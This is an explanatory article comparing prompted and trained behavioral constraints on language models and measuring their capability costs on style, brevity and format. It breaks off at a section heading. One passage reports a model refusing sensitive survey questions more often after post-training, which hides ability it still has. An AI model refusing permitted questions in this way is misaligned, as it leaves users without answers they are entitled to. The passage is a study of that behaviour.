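# Instructing versus training: what behavioral constraints cost a language model's capabilities

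## What is the difference between instructing a model and training it?

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, predicting each token from the text before it. Companies that build chatbots, coding tools and other products on these models usually want them to follow rules that have little to do with the task at hand, such as answering politely, replying in a form that other software can read, or refusing to write malware. These rules are behavioral constraints. A developer can state a constraint in the text the model reads before it answers (an instructed constraint) or train the model further until it follows the constraint without being told to (a trained constraint). Either method can make the model worse at its task. The choice also affects how well the constraint holds when a user tries to get the model to break it,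 and how hard the constraint is to remove.

### Where a model's behavior comes from

A model's behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In pretraining, the developer runs the model on an enormous collection of text and adjusts the weights to reduce its prediction errors. The resulting model continues text fluently but is a poor assistant, so the developer adapts it in a second phase, post-training. Olmo 3, a family of models with public data and intermediate versions, illustrates the scale of each phase. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the version with 7 billion weights was pretrained on 6 trillion tokens, and its reasoning variant was then trained on about 2.3 million example responses and about 200,000 pairs of better and worse answers. The technical report *Olmo 3* (2025) lists reinforcement learning as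 the last step.

Those stages correspond to the three usual methods of post-training, which *WildTrace* (2026) describes in the same sequence:

- Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) shows the model a request x and a good response y, and adjusts the weights to make that response more probable, token by token. In symbols, it minimizes −log p(y | x) over the examples.
- Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses two responses to the same request. It raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, and measures both against a frozen copy of the starting model so that the new model does not drift too far.
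- Reinforcement learning (RL) lets the model write its own answers, scores them, and makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score may come from a second model that predicts human preferences, or from a simple check such as whether the answer to a sum is right.

SFT trains a model to copy someone else's text, so the model picks up that text's length, subject matter and mistakes along with the behavior the developer wanted. RL optimizes only what the score measures, though it can do so strongly. It can also train a constraint and an ability together. In *Large Language Models*, Türkoğlu (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model with rewards for correct answers and for correct output format. The model's accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

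A LoRA adapter determines which numbers training changes, whatever the training signal. The developer freezes each large weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, A and B, whose scaled product is added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and adapters of rank 64 (the width of the thin matrices), the developer trains about 524,000 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or roughly 3%. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) used adapters of this rank to train eleven personas, from poetic to malevolent, into three small open-weight models (ones whose weights anyone can download). To make the training data, they prompted a larger model with a description of the persona and had it answer in character. They then trained the small model with DPO, marking those answers as preferred over its ordinary ones.

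A developer can instruct a model without training it by writing a system prompt, a text that the model reads before the conversation. Anthropic's web, desktop and mobile apps for its Claude models supply one at the start of every conversation, and the company revises it from time to time, according to its documentation page *System prompts*.

### The contrast in symbols

Write x for the user's request, y for the response and θ for the weights. Without the constraint, the model draws its responses from p(y | x; θ). An instruction s changes the condition and leaves the weights alone:

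p(y | s, x; θ)

Training changes θ to θ′, and the constraint then needs no mention:

p(y | x; θ′)

Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, set up their comparison of methods in much the same way. They treat the model as a function of its context, and note that one can alter either the context or the function. (They also test activation steering, which shifts the model's internal signals while it runs and leaves both the prompt and the stored weights as they were.)

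Deployed models nearly always combine instruction and training, as p(y | s, x; θ′), and each changes the effect of the other. In 2022 OpenAI trained GPT-3 with human feedback to produce InstructGPT. Türkoğlu reports that human raters found InstructGPT better at following stated constraints, so training had changed how well instructions worked. On a test of toxic text, InstructGPT did better than GPT-3 only when the prompt asked for respectful language, so the improvement depended on both the training and the prompt.

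Instructing and training differ in three practical ways. The first is who can make the change. Whoever writes the context can change the instructions s in minutes. Anthropic's app prompts do not apply to developers who use Claude through its API, so the same model can run under quite different instructions. Changing the weights θ requires access to them, or a training service from the company that holds them. Anyone with the hardware can change the weights of an open-weight model.

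Instructing and training also differ in cost. The model has to process a system prompt on every request, though developers usually reduce the cost by storing the processed text and reusing it. In July 2026 Anthropic charged a tenth of its normal input price for reading stored text, and 1.25 times the normal price for storing it for five minutes. Each time the model reads a 3,000-token prompt from storage, it therefore costs as much as 300 ordinary input tokens. This charge is small but recurs with every request. A trained constraint adds no text to the request, so its cost comes upfront, during training. According to Türkoğlu, SFT and RL together took about 65 petaflop/s-days of computation (a unit of total arithmetic) for the largest InstructGPT models, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. That is under 2%, although it leaves out the cost of paying people to write and rank answers.

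Training also applies to every request, including ones nobody had in mind, whereas an instruction applies only to the conversations that contain it. Tang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, trained models to estimate nutrients from English descriptions of meals. Given the input "Hello, world!", one such model replied with a carbohydrate count. Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion weights, recognized 99.6% of unrelated requests as having nothing to do with food before the training and 10.7% afterwards.

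### Style, format and safety

The constraints come in three kinds, and all three appear in Anthropic's system prompt of November 9, 2026 for Claude Opus 5, published as *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026). A style constraint governs the model's manner, such as the rule that Claude should not curse unless the user asks for it or curses a lot. A format constraint governs the shape of the output, such as the rule that Claude uses bullet points when the user wants them or when the material has enough parts to need them. Many businesses need far stricter formats, such as output that a program can read without error. Software outside the model can enforce these by blocking every token that would break the format, a method called constrained decoding. A safety constraint governs what the model will help with, such as the rule that Claude must not write malicious code, even for a stated educational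 purpose.

These kinds of constraint overlap. A refusal has a tone, and a demand for brevity is partly about style and partly about format. Even when a prompt contains a rule, the behavior may come from training. For example, Anthropic's prompt describes Claude as intellectually curious, but Maiya and colleagues list curiosity among the traits that leading laboratories deliberately train into their models.

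### Capability cost

Capability cost is the model's score on a task without the constraint minus its score with it. Two reporting habits make this difference easy to misread. Suppose a hypothetical model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. Its developer wants it to sound warm and tries a prompt, then tries supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on a few thousand conversations rewritten to sound warm.

| Version of the model | Correct out of 100 | Loss in percentage points | Relative loss |
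|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 | – | – |
| Original with a prompt asking for warmth | 76 | 4 | 5% |
| Trained on the warm conversations | 68 | 12 | 15% |
| Trained on the same conversations, not rewritten | 70 | 10 | 12.5% |

If a model's score drops from 80 to 68 after training, the loss can be correctly reported as 12 points or as 15%. The same point loss is a larger percentage of a lower starting score. A weaker model that drops from 20 to 16 loses 20% of its score, while the same 4-point loss is only 5% for a model that starts at 80.

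The last row of the table is the neutral control, a model trained on the same data without the constraint. Training on those conversations alone lowered the score by 10 points, perhaps because they were chatty and the test was not, so the warmth itself accounts for only 2 points of the loss in the row above. By that measure, training the constraint in lowers the score less than prompting for it does. But a developer who trains the model only to make it warm still loses all 12 points.

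In *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) revisited an earlier finding that training models to be warm makes them less reliable. They fine-tuned three models on 15,870 conversations that ChatGPT users had shared, once with the replies rewritten to sound warm and once with the replies unaltered. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0.39 before training, 0.41 after training on the warm replies and 0.25 after training on the unaltered ones. A DeepSeek-R1 model fell from 0.82 to 0.59 with the warm replies and to 0.55 with the unaltered ones. Without the unaltered replies as a control, warmth would seem to have caused the DeepSeek model's decline. However, only the warm replies were rewritten, so the difference between the two versions includes anything else the rewriting changed.

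A control also tests only the effects of the data it includes. *Represented but misread* (2026) investigates why the language model OLMo 2 7B got worse at judging the authorship of texts after its official fine-tuning. The study trained one version on background conversations alone and others on the same conversations plus authorship judgments with correct, stereotyped or random labels. The comparison showed that the labels influence the model's answers. But the version trained on background conversations alone did not reproduce the decline, so the cause of the decline remained unresolved.

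A fair comparison between a prompt and training must also hold the level of safety fixed. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) builds this condition into its definition of capability cost, which is the ability lost in bringing a model to a fixed level of safety. Without it, a prompt that the model ignores half the time may look better than training that works, because the prompt may reduce the model's ability very little.

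When a constraint concerns safety or human preferences, researchers usually call the resulting loss of capability the alignment tax. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell et al., 2021) contains an early use of the phrase for language models. It examined how making an assistant helpful, honest and harmless would affect its abilities, and it compared instructing with training. Askell and colleagues instructed a model by putting a prompt C before the text X, so that the model worked from P(X | C). They also trained a version whose plain P(X) imitated the prompted one, a technique they called context distillation. The prompt reduced the abilities of their small models somewhat but hardly affected the large ones. In 2022, the RL stage of InstructGPT's training lowered scores on several public language tests, and mixing some pretraining into that stage recovered part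 of the loss.

Later definitions are tidier but in some ways less careful. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the score after safety training from the score of the pretrained model, without including a neutral control. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the tax as a loss that safety training will "inevitably" cause, which assumes something that experiments should test.

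### Lost, hidden or disobedient

A lower score can mean that the model has lost an ability, that it still has the ability but does not show it, or that it did the task but broke the constraint. Most benchmarks count all three as wrong answers.

In *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) distinguished lost knowledge from hidden knowledge in a small model trained from scratch on invented biographies. Once the model knew every fact, they trained it only on new people whose details overlapped with one half of the old biographies. Recall of the other half collapsed. Much of that recall returned as training on the new people continued, although the training never repeated the old facts. They argue that early training pushes all the stored facts in one common direction, which tilts the model toward the new answers but leaves the old facts intact relative to each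 other. The push reverses once the model has learned the new facts. A slower erosion of individual facts follows, which is real loss. A single test during the collapse could not have distinguished lost knowledge from hidden knowledge. A small model trained on invented biographies is very different from a commercial chatbot, but removing one direction from each weight update also restored old facts in an ordinary pretrained model.

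Refusals can also hide ability. *The Alignment Veto* (Zahraei, Tur and colleagues, 2025) compared 26 models' answers to opinion survey questions from the Middle East and North Africa with the answers of the people surveyed. For a 32-billion-weight OLMo model, the refusal rate on sensitive questions rose from 9.3% after SFT to 18.6% after DPO and 35.7% after RL. The answers it did give were no further from the survey averages after DPO and RL than after SFT, scoring 0.599 after SFT, 0.670 after DPO and 0.667 after RL, where 1 is a perfect match. Marking refusals as errors would have made the model's ability appear to decline steeply. The evidence is limited despite the number of models, because only 29 questions counted as sensitive and the set of answered questions changes as refusals rise.

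Tang and colleagues found that eight models fine-tuned on mathematics improved from 40.6% to 65.0% on problems with formatting rules, but their success at following the rules fell from 50.1% to 21.3%. One model solved a polynomial problem correctly but failed because it wrote a capital R where the instructions allowed only lowercase letters. Across all their experiments, they report an average loss of 33.2 percentage points in "general capabilities". Six of the eleven scores behind that average mainly measure whether the model followed instructions, replied in the user's language or identified requests unrelated to food. Those six fell by about 40 points on average, while the other five, which test reading, arithmetic and planning, fell by about 25.

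## How much capability does an instruction cost, and why?

An instruction doesn't change a model's weights, so any ability the model loses returns when the developer deletes the instruction. The model's score can still fall while the instruction is in force. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured this fall in *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving*, using constraints that should not have lowered the score because the model had already met them unprompted.

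### Constraints the model had already met

Their measure is called SustainScore. They give a model a set of tasks and keep only the ones it solves. They then turn features of each correct answer into constraints, add these to the original task and run the model again:

SustainScore = tasks solved both without and with the constraints ÷ tasks solved without them

If a correct answer had 18 sentences and never used the word "metal", the new prompt might require at least 18 sentences and forbid "metal". The main test adds five constraints to each task, one each for length, keywords, method, style and structure. Scripts extract the length constraints (such as a number of words, sentences or lines) and the keyword constraints (words to include or avoid) from the answer. For the other three, a language model describes the answer's approach, tone or organization in a sentence. Qi and colleagues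 checked 200 of the resulting constraints by hand, and 195 matched the original answer.

The experiment tested 21 models on 1,000 mathematics problems, 1,200 questions that require combining facts from several documents, and just over 300 programming tasks. For some of these models, the table gives the percentage of solved tasks that the model solved again.

| Model | Mathematics | Multi-document questions | Code | Average |
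|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96.7 | 85.0 | 92.6 | 91.4 |
| Qwen3-235B | 97.8 | 83.2 | 84.7 | 88.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 84.5 | 73.0 | 86.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 92.9 | 78.9 | 61.2 | 77.7 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 94.3 | 83.6 | 50.8 | 76.3 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 89.9 | 66.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, had the highest average of the 21. GPT-4.1-mini scored 90.9% on IFEval, a standard test of whether models follow instructions, yet it solved only half of its programming tasks a second time. So a model can follow instructions well and still do its task worse because of them.

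Two of the failures had very different causes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 made a reasoning error when it had to add up three people's crabs under four constraints. It correctly found that they had 40, 36 and 46, but gave the total as 86 instead of 122, apparently leaving out the 36. Gemini 2.5 Flash failed because a constraint clashed with the way the task was scored. It had to write a C function with a specified name, and the constraint required the word "close" in a function or variable name. It put the word in the function's name, so the tests could not find the function, although the function's logic was correct. Using the word in a variable name would have satisfied both requirements.

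Clashes of this kind probably explain part of the poor results on code. When Qi and colleagues applied one type of constraint at a time to the fifteen smaller models, 70.0% of the code solutions stayed intact under keyword constraints and 87.4% under structure constraints. The code results may be unreliable, though, because the study lists the same unconstrained accuracy, 77.1%, for five of its six largest models.

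### How much of the loss comes from the constraints?

SustainScore has a built-in bias because it starts from tasks the model has already solved once. For example, a model might always solve 60 of 100 problems, solve another 20 half the time depending on the wording, and never solve the remaining 20. On the first run it solves 70. If the prompts are then reworded harmlessly, it will solve about 65 of those 70 again, for a SustainScore of 93%. It will also solve about 5 of the 10 borderline problems it missed before, so its accuracy is still 70%. SustainScore leaves out those gains, so it is not the same as capability cost. Qi and colleagues had the models pick the most probable token at every step, so an identical prompt should give nearly the same answer each time, but any change to the prompt can still change whether the model solves a borderline problem.

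We can estimate the size of this effect from one of their controls. They rewrote the mathematics problems to be as long as the constrained versions without adding any requirement, and ran six models on them.

| Model | Solved again, longer paraphrase (%) | Solved again, five constraints (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.7 | 86.5 | 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 87.2 | 5.4 |
| OpenReasoning-Nemotron-14B | 95.7 | 91.1 | 4.6 |
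| Qwen2.5-14B | 93.2 | 90.3 | 2.9 |
| GLM-Z1-32B | 97.9 | 89.9 | 8.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 95.5 | 91.3 | 4.2 |

On average, the models lost 5.4% of their solved problems with the paraphrase and 10.6% with the constraints, so about half of the measured loss would have occurred without any constraint. Qi and colleagues call the loss from paraphrasing negligible, but subtracting it leaves about 5 points, which is the better estimate of how much five easy constraints reduced these models' performance in mathematics.

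With a single constraint, the fifteen smaller models again solved between 87.5% and 90.4% of the mathematics problems they had solved before, depending on the type of constraint. With all five constraints, they averaged 87.0%. Most of the loss therefore comes with the first change to the prompt, as one would expect if borderline problems account for much of it. Similarly, when Qi and colleagues raised the number of required keywords from 1 to 16, performance fell steeply over the first five and then leveled off. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 96.7% in mathematics is within the range that the smaller models reached with a paraphrase alone, so there is no good evidence that the constraints reduced its performance there.

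There was no such control for code or for the multi-document questions. Rewording alone is unlikely to make GPT-4.1-mini fail half of the programs it had just written correctly, but it is unknown how much of the loss comes from worse programming and how much from clashes with the tests.

Adjusting the prompt did not help much either. Putting the constraints first, or telling the model to prioritize a correct solution, changed most scores by no more than a few points. Telling GLM-Z1-32B to think first and then meet the constraints lowered its score from 89.9% to 77.9%.

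### Why banning commas shortens the answer

Mathematics answers and programs are either right or wrong, but a constraint can make the answer to an open question, such as how vaccines work, less thorough without making it wrong. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) put 40 such questions to seven instruction-tuned models, meaning models that had been through post-training. They added one small ban at a time: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", linking words such as "however", or one of two combinations. A judge model then compared the answers with and without the ban side by side and rated each from 1 to 10 for how thoroughly it covered the topic.

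Ratings fell for every model, by between 14% and 48% depending on the model and the judge. Banning commas cut Llama 3.1 8B's answers from an average of 685 tokens to 297. Larger models did no better. Ratings fell by 34.7% for Llama 3.3 70B and 31.0% for GPT-4o-mini, compared with 25.9% for the 8B model. Ten people with graduate-level scientific training also rated answers from three of the models, without knowing which answers were constrained. Their ratings for comprehensiveness fell by 17% for Mistral 7B, 27% for Llama 3.1 8B and 47% for Qwen 2.5 7B. Their ratings for correctness fell less, by 6%, 11% and 22% respectively.

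The size of the loss depends heavily on how it is measured. When the judge rated Llama's answers one at a time, the average drop was 3.5%. When it compared them side by side, the drop was 23.4%. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that one-at-a-time scoring, which is common, misses most of the loss. That is plausible, since a judge may not notice what an answer leaves out until it sees a fuller one. But the two figures also measure different things. The side-by-side figure covers only comprehensiveness, while the other also averages in clarity and general helpfulness, which a short answer can have.

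The constrained answers also contained only 49.8% of the separate factual claims in the unconstrained answers. Some of the missing claims are probably just normal variation, because a second unconstrained answer would not repeat every claim in the first one either, and the count has no control for this. When Mistral 7B could not use lists, its answers were slightly longer than before but still contained only 59% of the original claims.

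The models can largely write a thorough answer without commas. In a smaller test with ten questions and two bans, the model first answered freely and then rewrote its answer to obey the ban. Llama 3.1 8B's rewrites kept 96% of the length of its free answers, compared with 49% when it had to answer and obey the ban in one step. Rewriting raised the figure from 52% to 91% for Mistral 7B and from 13% to 59% for Qwen 2.5 7B. On the vaccine question, Qwen wrote 402 words freely, 55 when banned from using the word "the", and 323 when rewriting to obey that ban. However, the rewriting prompt told the model to stay comprehensive and the one-step prompt did not, so some of the recovery may come from that instruction rather than from the second pass.

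Under the same bans, the ratings of base models (the versions before post-training) changed by +7% for Qwen, −8% for Llama and −11% for Mistral. The judge preferred the unconstrained answer in 45% to 59% of pairs for the base models, compared with 78% to nearly 100% for the instruction-tuned versions.

This suggests that instruction tuning itself causes later instructions to reduce a model's capabilities. Post-training rewards a fairly narrow style of answer, with a friendly opening, headings, numbered steps and bold terms. If a model learns to be thorough as part of that style, a rule that blocks some of the style can also make the model less thorough, so that it gives a short, plain reply. A base model hasn't learned to link thoroughness with that style.

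The clearest example is a rule that restricts only the first few words of an answer. When Qwen 2.5 7B was not allowed to open with a phrase such as "Certainly!", its answers shrank from 448 words to 113 and became 40% less comprehensive. Llama 3.1 8B's answers became 18% less comprehensive. Requiring a professional tone reduced comprehensiveness by 20% for Qwen and 13% for Llama, and requiring hedged language reduced it by about 26% for both.

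There are two reasons for doubt. First, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues give compliance rates for only two models, both instruction-tuned, which obeyed the bans about 95% of the time. A base model that ignored the comma ban would also show no loss. Second, someone who bans pleasantries may well want a short answer, and instruction tuning teaches models to guess what users want. The model may therefore be misjudging the request rather than failing to organize a long answer. Adding "answer in full" to the one-step prompt would help distinguish these two explanations.

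The kind of post-training may also matter. On mathematics, Qi and colleagues found somewhat higher SustainScores in models trained with RL than in models from the same family trained with SFT: 95.8% against 92.8% at 32 billion weights, and 71.6% against 65.3% at 1.5 billion. They suggest that RL may make models more robust to constraints. But those two RL models may lose less because they ignore more of the constraints, since their IFEval scores for instruction following are 52.8% and 29.0%, against 87.4% and 53.8% for their SFT counterparts. In the two families where the RL model followed instructions almost as well as the SFT model, its SustainScore was higher by 1.8 and 0.8 points.

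### Attention, planning and room to reason

Researchers have proposed three explanations for why an instruction lowers performance, and none has had a decisive test.

Qi and colleagues suspect that the constraint distracts the model. When a language model predicts a token, each of its attention heads gives every earlier token a weight. For each head, the researchers took the smallest set of tokens that together held half of the weight, then divided the constraint's share of that set by its share of the whole context. In seven models working on mathematics, this ratio was higher in failed answers than in successful ones, and the gap widened toward the end of the answer. This is only a correlation, because a model may attend more to the constraint after it has made a mistake, and harder problems may cause both the failures and the extra attention. Showing that attention causes the errors would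 require reducing attention to the constraint and checking whether the answers improve.

Adding an instruction can help a model follow its other instructions rather than distract it. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that looks for pairs of conflicting constraints, such as "comprehensive" and "within 200 words", and adds an instruction that reconciles them, such as to use sections with bullet points for key details. Violations fell by 39% compared with ordinary prompting, with no loss on three reasoning benchmarks. The benchmarks are a weak test of whether added instructions distract the model, since the method adds nothing when it finds no conflict. Still, the wording of an instruction evidently matters as well as its length.

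The second explanation is that the model plans a poorer answer. The best evidence for it is that much of the lost length comes back when the model writes an answer first and applies the constraint by rewriting it in a second pass. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues also tried to detect the plan directly. They fitted a linear predictor to each model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The predictor explained between 51% and 94% of the variation in answer length in five instruction-tuned models, and none in two base models. But two thirds of the prompts contained a ban, which a predictor can easily detect, and if a ban makes answers much shorter, detecting it is enough to predict length fairly well. This could also explain why the prediction worked best in the models that lost the most.

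The third and simplest explanation is that an instruction can shorten a model's reasoning or move it after the answer, and models do better on many problems when they write out their reasoning first. *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (Jo, 2026) gives a small example, which asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, since the car has to be there. With a ten-line prompt that made it go through the situation and the goal first, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was right in all of 100 trials. Jo then put the same reasoning steps into the prompt of a commercial interview coach, which was more than 60 lines long and included instructions to lead with specifics. Accuracy fell to 0% with one user profile and 30% with another, over 20 trials each. In one answer, the model wrote "Short answer: Walk." and only then reasoned that the car must be at the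 car wash.

Jo blames the order, with the answer coming before the reasoning, and that answer supports this explanation. But the long prompt differed from the short one in many ways, and Jo did not test it with only the answer-first lines removed. The evidence also comes from a single question, with the model's separate thinking mode off. A required format can create the same problem if the answer field comes before the reasoning field.

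### What happens when a prompt asks for brevity

Requests for shorter answers test this third explanation most directly, and one such request went wrong in April 2026 in Claude Code, Anthropic's widely used programming assistant. In Claude Code, the model works through a task by calling tools, for instance to edit a file or run tests, and writes short messages between calls. Anthropic was about to release Claude Opus 4.7, which wrote more than its predecessor. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the extra text made the model smarter on hard problems but used more tokens. On April 16, the company therefore added two limits to the system prompt: at most 25 words between tool calls, and at most 100 words in the final response unless the task required more detail.

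Anthropic had tested the new prompt for several weeks without seeing a drop in any evaluation it ran. After users complained about quality, it ran a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt one at a time to see the effect of each. One evaluation then showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the limits on April 20. Two other problems had made the cause harder to identify. Anthropic had lowered the default amount of reasoning in March, and a bug had been deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions.

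A drop of this size is easy to miss. On a test of 500 tasks that a model solves 80% of the time, two runs will often differ by 2 or 3 points by chance. For the same reason, a 3% drop on one test out of many would not mean much if it had appeared in only one model. Anthropic did not name the evaluation, and it says the limits hurt performance in combination with other prompt changes, so the figure is not a general estimate of how much brevity instructions reduce capability. The company also addressed the verbosity through training and changes to how the product displays the model's thinking. It published no separate results for these, so instruction and training can't be compared here on a frontier model.

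*Self-Training Elicits Concise Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Munkhbat, Ho and colleagues, 2025) tested several brevity prompts on five smaller models, with 1.5 to 7 billion weights, using the GSM8K problems. On average, adding "be concise" shortened the answers by 11.5% with almost no loss of accuracy, while a limit of 100 words shortened them by 32% and lowered accuracy by 10% relative to the original. The effect of the limit varied widely between models. It had almost no effect on two models specialized in mathematics, but Qwen2.5-3B cut its answers from 301 tokens to 69, far below 100 words, and its accuracy fell from 84.4% to 63.8%.

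Other studies have found that brevity makes models more accurate. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) reports the largest gain, with limits of 10 to 50 words raising the accuracy of four large models by 26 points, from 40.2%. But Hakim tested only 115 of 1,485 problems, chosen because small models had done better on them than large ones. This selection creates the reverse of SustainScore's bias, because large models will tend to improve on problems they did badly on after any change to the prompt, and Hakim did not test a neutral change. The small models, which had done well on these problems, lost 3 points. When the prompt demanded only the answer, with no reasoning, accuracy fell for both groups.

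### Prompted and trained brevity compared

Munkhbat and colleagues also trained their five models to answer briefly. They showed each model a few concise worked solutions, had it solve training problems the same way, and fine-tuned it on its shortest correct answer to each problem. When GSM8K answers were about 68% of their original length, the prompted models kept 90% of their accuracy and the trained models kept 98%. The setup somewhat favored training, because the trained models had practiced on the same kind of problem and learned only from correct answers. Even so, this is fairly strong evidence for training, at least for small models and easy mathematics.

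The evidence is less clear for reasoning models, which write thousands of tokens of working before they answer. In *CRISP*, Sang, Xu and colleagues (2026) used a form of context distillation to train such models to follow a brevity prompt without being given it. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, a set of moderately hard problems, the prompt shortened the output by 39% and training shortened it by 57%, while accuracy stayed at about 96% in both cases. On AIME 2025, a much harder competition, accuracy fell from 70.4% to 62.1% with the prompt and to 58.8% after training. Training also shortened the output more, by 28% against 14% for the prompt, so it is hard to say which method reduces accuracy more at a given length. The accuracy gap between the two methods amounts to only one of the competition's 30 problems.

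A milder instruction, which warned against shortening too much on hard problems, did better. Prompting with it gave a score of 63.7% with 5% less text, while training it in gave 65.8% with 17% less. Qwen3-14B, however, scored higher with the prompt than with the training.

Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Starts, Better Ends*, ran nearly the same comparison with their own version of the CRISP method and got the opposite result:

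| Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025 | Accuracy with a limit of about 30,000 tokens (%) | Accuracy with a limit of 8,192 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.4 | 26.3 |
| With a brevity prompt | 62.1 | 34.6 |
| With brevity trained in by the CRISP method | 58.8 | 39.6 |

The main difference is how much the model could write before the test cut it off. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, the original model often ran out of space, so shorter reasoning let it finish more problems. At 30,000 tokens it had enough space, and shorter reasoning only removed work it needed. When a study finds that brevity improves accuracy, the gain may therefore come from the study's token limit. Qi and colleagues also used a limit of 8,192 tokens, so some of the failures they recorded for reasoning models could be unfinished answers. Dong and colleagues' own method first fine-tunes the model on its correct short answers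 and then applies the CRISP training. It reached 42.1% with the lower limit, but they picked the best version of each trained model separately for each benchmark, which somewhat inflates the results for training.

*Contrastive On-Policy Distillation* (2026) used a model with 2 billion weights as its own teacher. The training favored text to which the model assigned a higher probability after a prompt for light thinking than after a contrasting prompt. Answers became 64% shorter, and average accuracy rose by 3.8 points.

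RL can train brevity by rewarding correct answers and penalizing length, but the balance between the two is hard to get right. *Selective Latent Thinking* (2026) includes a test in which Llama-3.2-1B received a reward of 1 for a correct answer and lost 0.005 for every token. After 50 steps of training, its answers on GSM8K had shrunk from 78 tokens to 29, and its accuracy had fallen from 53.9% to 35.6%. The average reward still rose, from about 0.54 − 0.39 = 0.15 to about 0.36 − 0.15 = 0.21, because the reduction in the length penalty outweighed the loss in accuracy.

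One remedy is to penalize only correct answers for their length, so that a wrong answer gains no reward for being short. According to *Think Dense, Not Long* (2026), simple combinations of correctness and length rewards still often lower performance, partly because the penalty doesn't depend on how hard the problem is. *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), a survey, describes refinements such as adjusting the penalty to the model's current accuracy or making it more lenient toward long answers. Even so, there seems to be a limit to how far answers can be shortened. In *Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025), accuracy collapses once a penalty pushes answers below the length the model needs.

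NVIDIA's *DLER* (2025) uses the simplest penalty, cutting off any answer that exceeds a limit, and attributes the accuracy losses in earlier work to poor RL technique rather than to the penalty. With better technique, reasoning models wrote over 70% less without losing accuracy. No brevity prompt in Sang and colleagues' tests cut length by more than 43%. The models and tests were different, so this is not a fair comparison of how much capability each method loses, but it suggests that well-designed training can shorten reasoning much further than a prompt can.

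## Does requiring a format make a model reason worse?

Much of what language models write goes to other software. The usual format is JSON, which labels each value so that a program can find it, as in {"reason": "45 − 5 = 40", "answer": 40}. Models seldom use it unprompted. In *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026), four models given no format instructions solved 77% to 85% of the GSM8K school mathematics problems, but none of their answers was valid JSON.

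A developer can ask for the format, enforce it or train the model to use it. Software can enforce a format because it can check the format at every token, which it can't do for the limits on length and wording in the previous section.

### Asking, enforcing and training

Developers ask for a format by describing it in the prompt, often with a schema (a formal list of the required fields) and a few examples, but the model may still get the format wrong.

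Constrained decoding enforces the format. At each step, the software sets the probability of each token that would break the format to zero, then scales up the rest so that they again add up to 1:

p_C(t | text so far) = p(t | text so far) × v(t) / Z

Here v(t) is 1 if the format allows token t at that point and 0 otherwise, and Z is the total probability of the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model has to label kidney beans as "safe" or "unsafe" to eat raw, and the format allows only those two words. Without that restriction, the model starts its answer with "safe" 60% of the time, and in nine of ten such cases it continues with "only when cooked". The other 40% of the time, it answers only "unsafe".

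| Answer | Without enforcement (%) | With enforcement (%) |
|---|---|---|
| "safe only when cooked" | 54 | 0 |
| "safe" | 6 | 60 |
| "unsafe" | 40 | 40 |

The format allows both first words, so the software changes nothing at the first step. But once the model has written "safe", the software blocks "only", which turns a correct answer into a dangerous one. The software checks only the next token. Choosing among complete valid answers in proportion to their original probabilities, 6 to 40, would produce "unsafe" 87% of the time. Doing this exactly takes too much computation for real formats, but researchers have developed approximations.

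Training, whether by SFT or RL, makes valid output more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Early evidence that formats hurt

The current debate goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which compared five models' answers in free text, in requested formats and in JSON mode, a setting that makes a model return valid JSON. On reasoning tasks, stricter methods generally gave lower scores. GPT-3.5 Turbo solved 76.0% of GSM8K problems in free text and 74.7% when told to reply in JSON, but only 49.3% when the prompt also specified the fields. Almost all of its JSON was readable, so malformed output can't explain the drop. Malformed output may explain much of Claude 3 Haiku's larger drop, from 87.0% to 23.4%, since about 60% of its JSON answers on GSM8K were unreadable.

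JSON mode did especially badly when the task was to join the last letters of several words. In every reply, GPT-3.5 Turbo put the answer field before the reasoning field, so it answered before reasoning. On classification tasks, such as choosing a diagnosis from a list of 49 diseases, JSON mode often matched or beat free text, perhaps because it narrowed the possible answers.

These results left open whether the request or the enforcement did the damage.

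### Splitting the format tax

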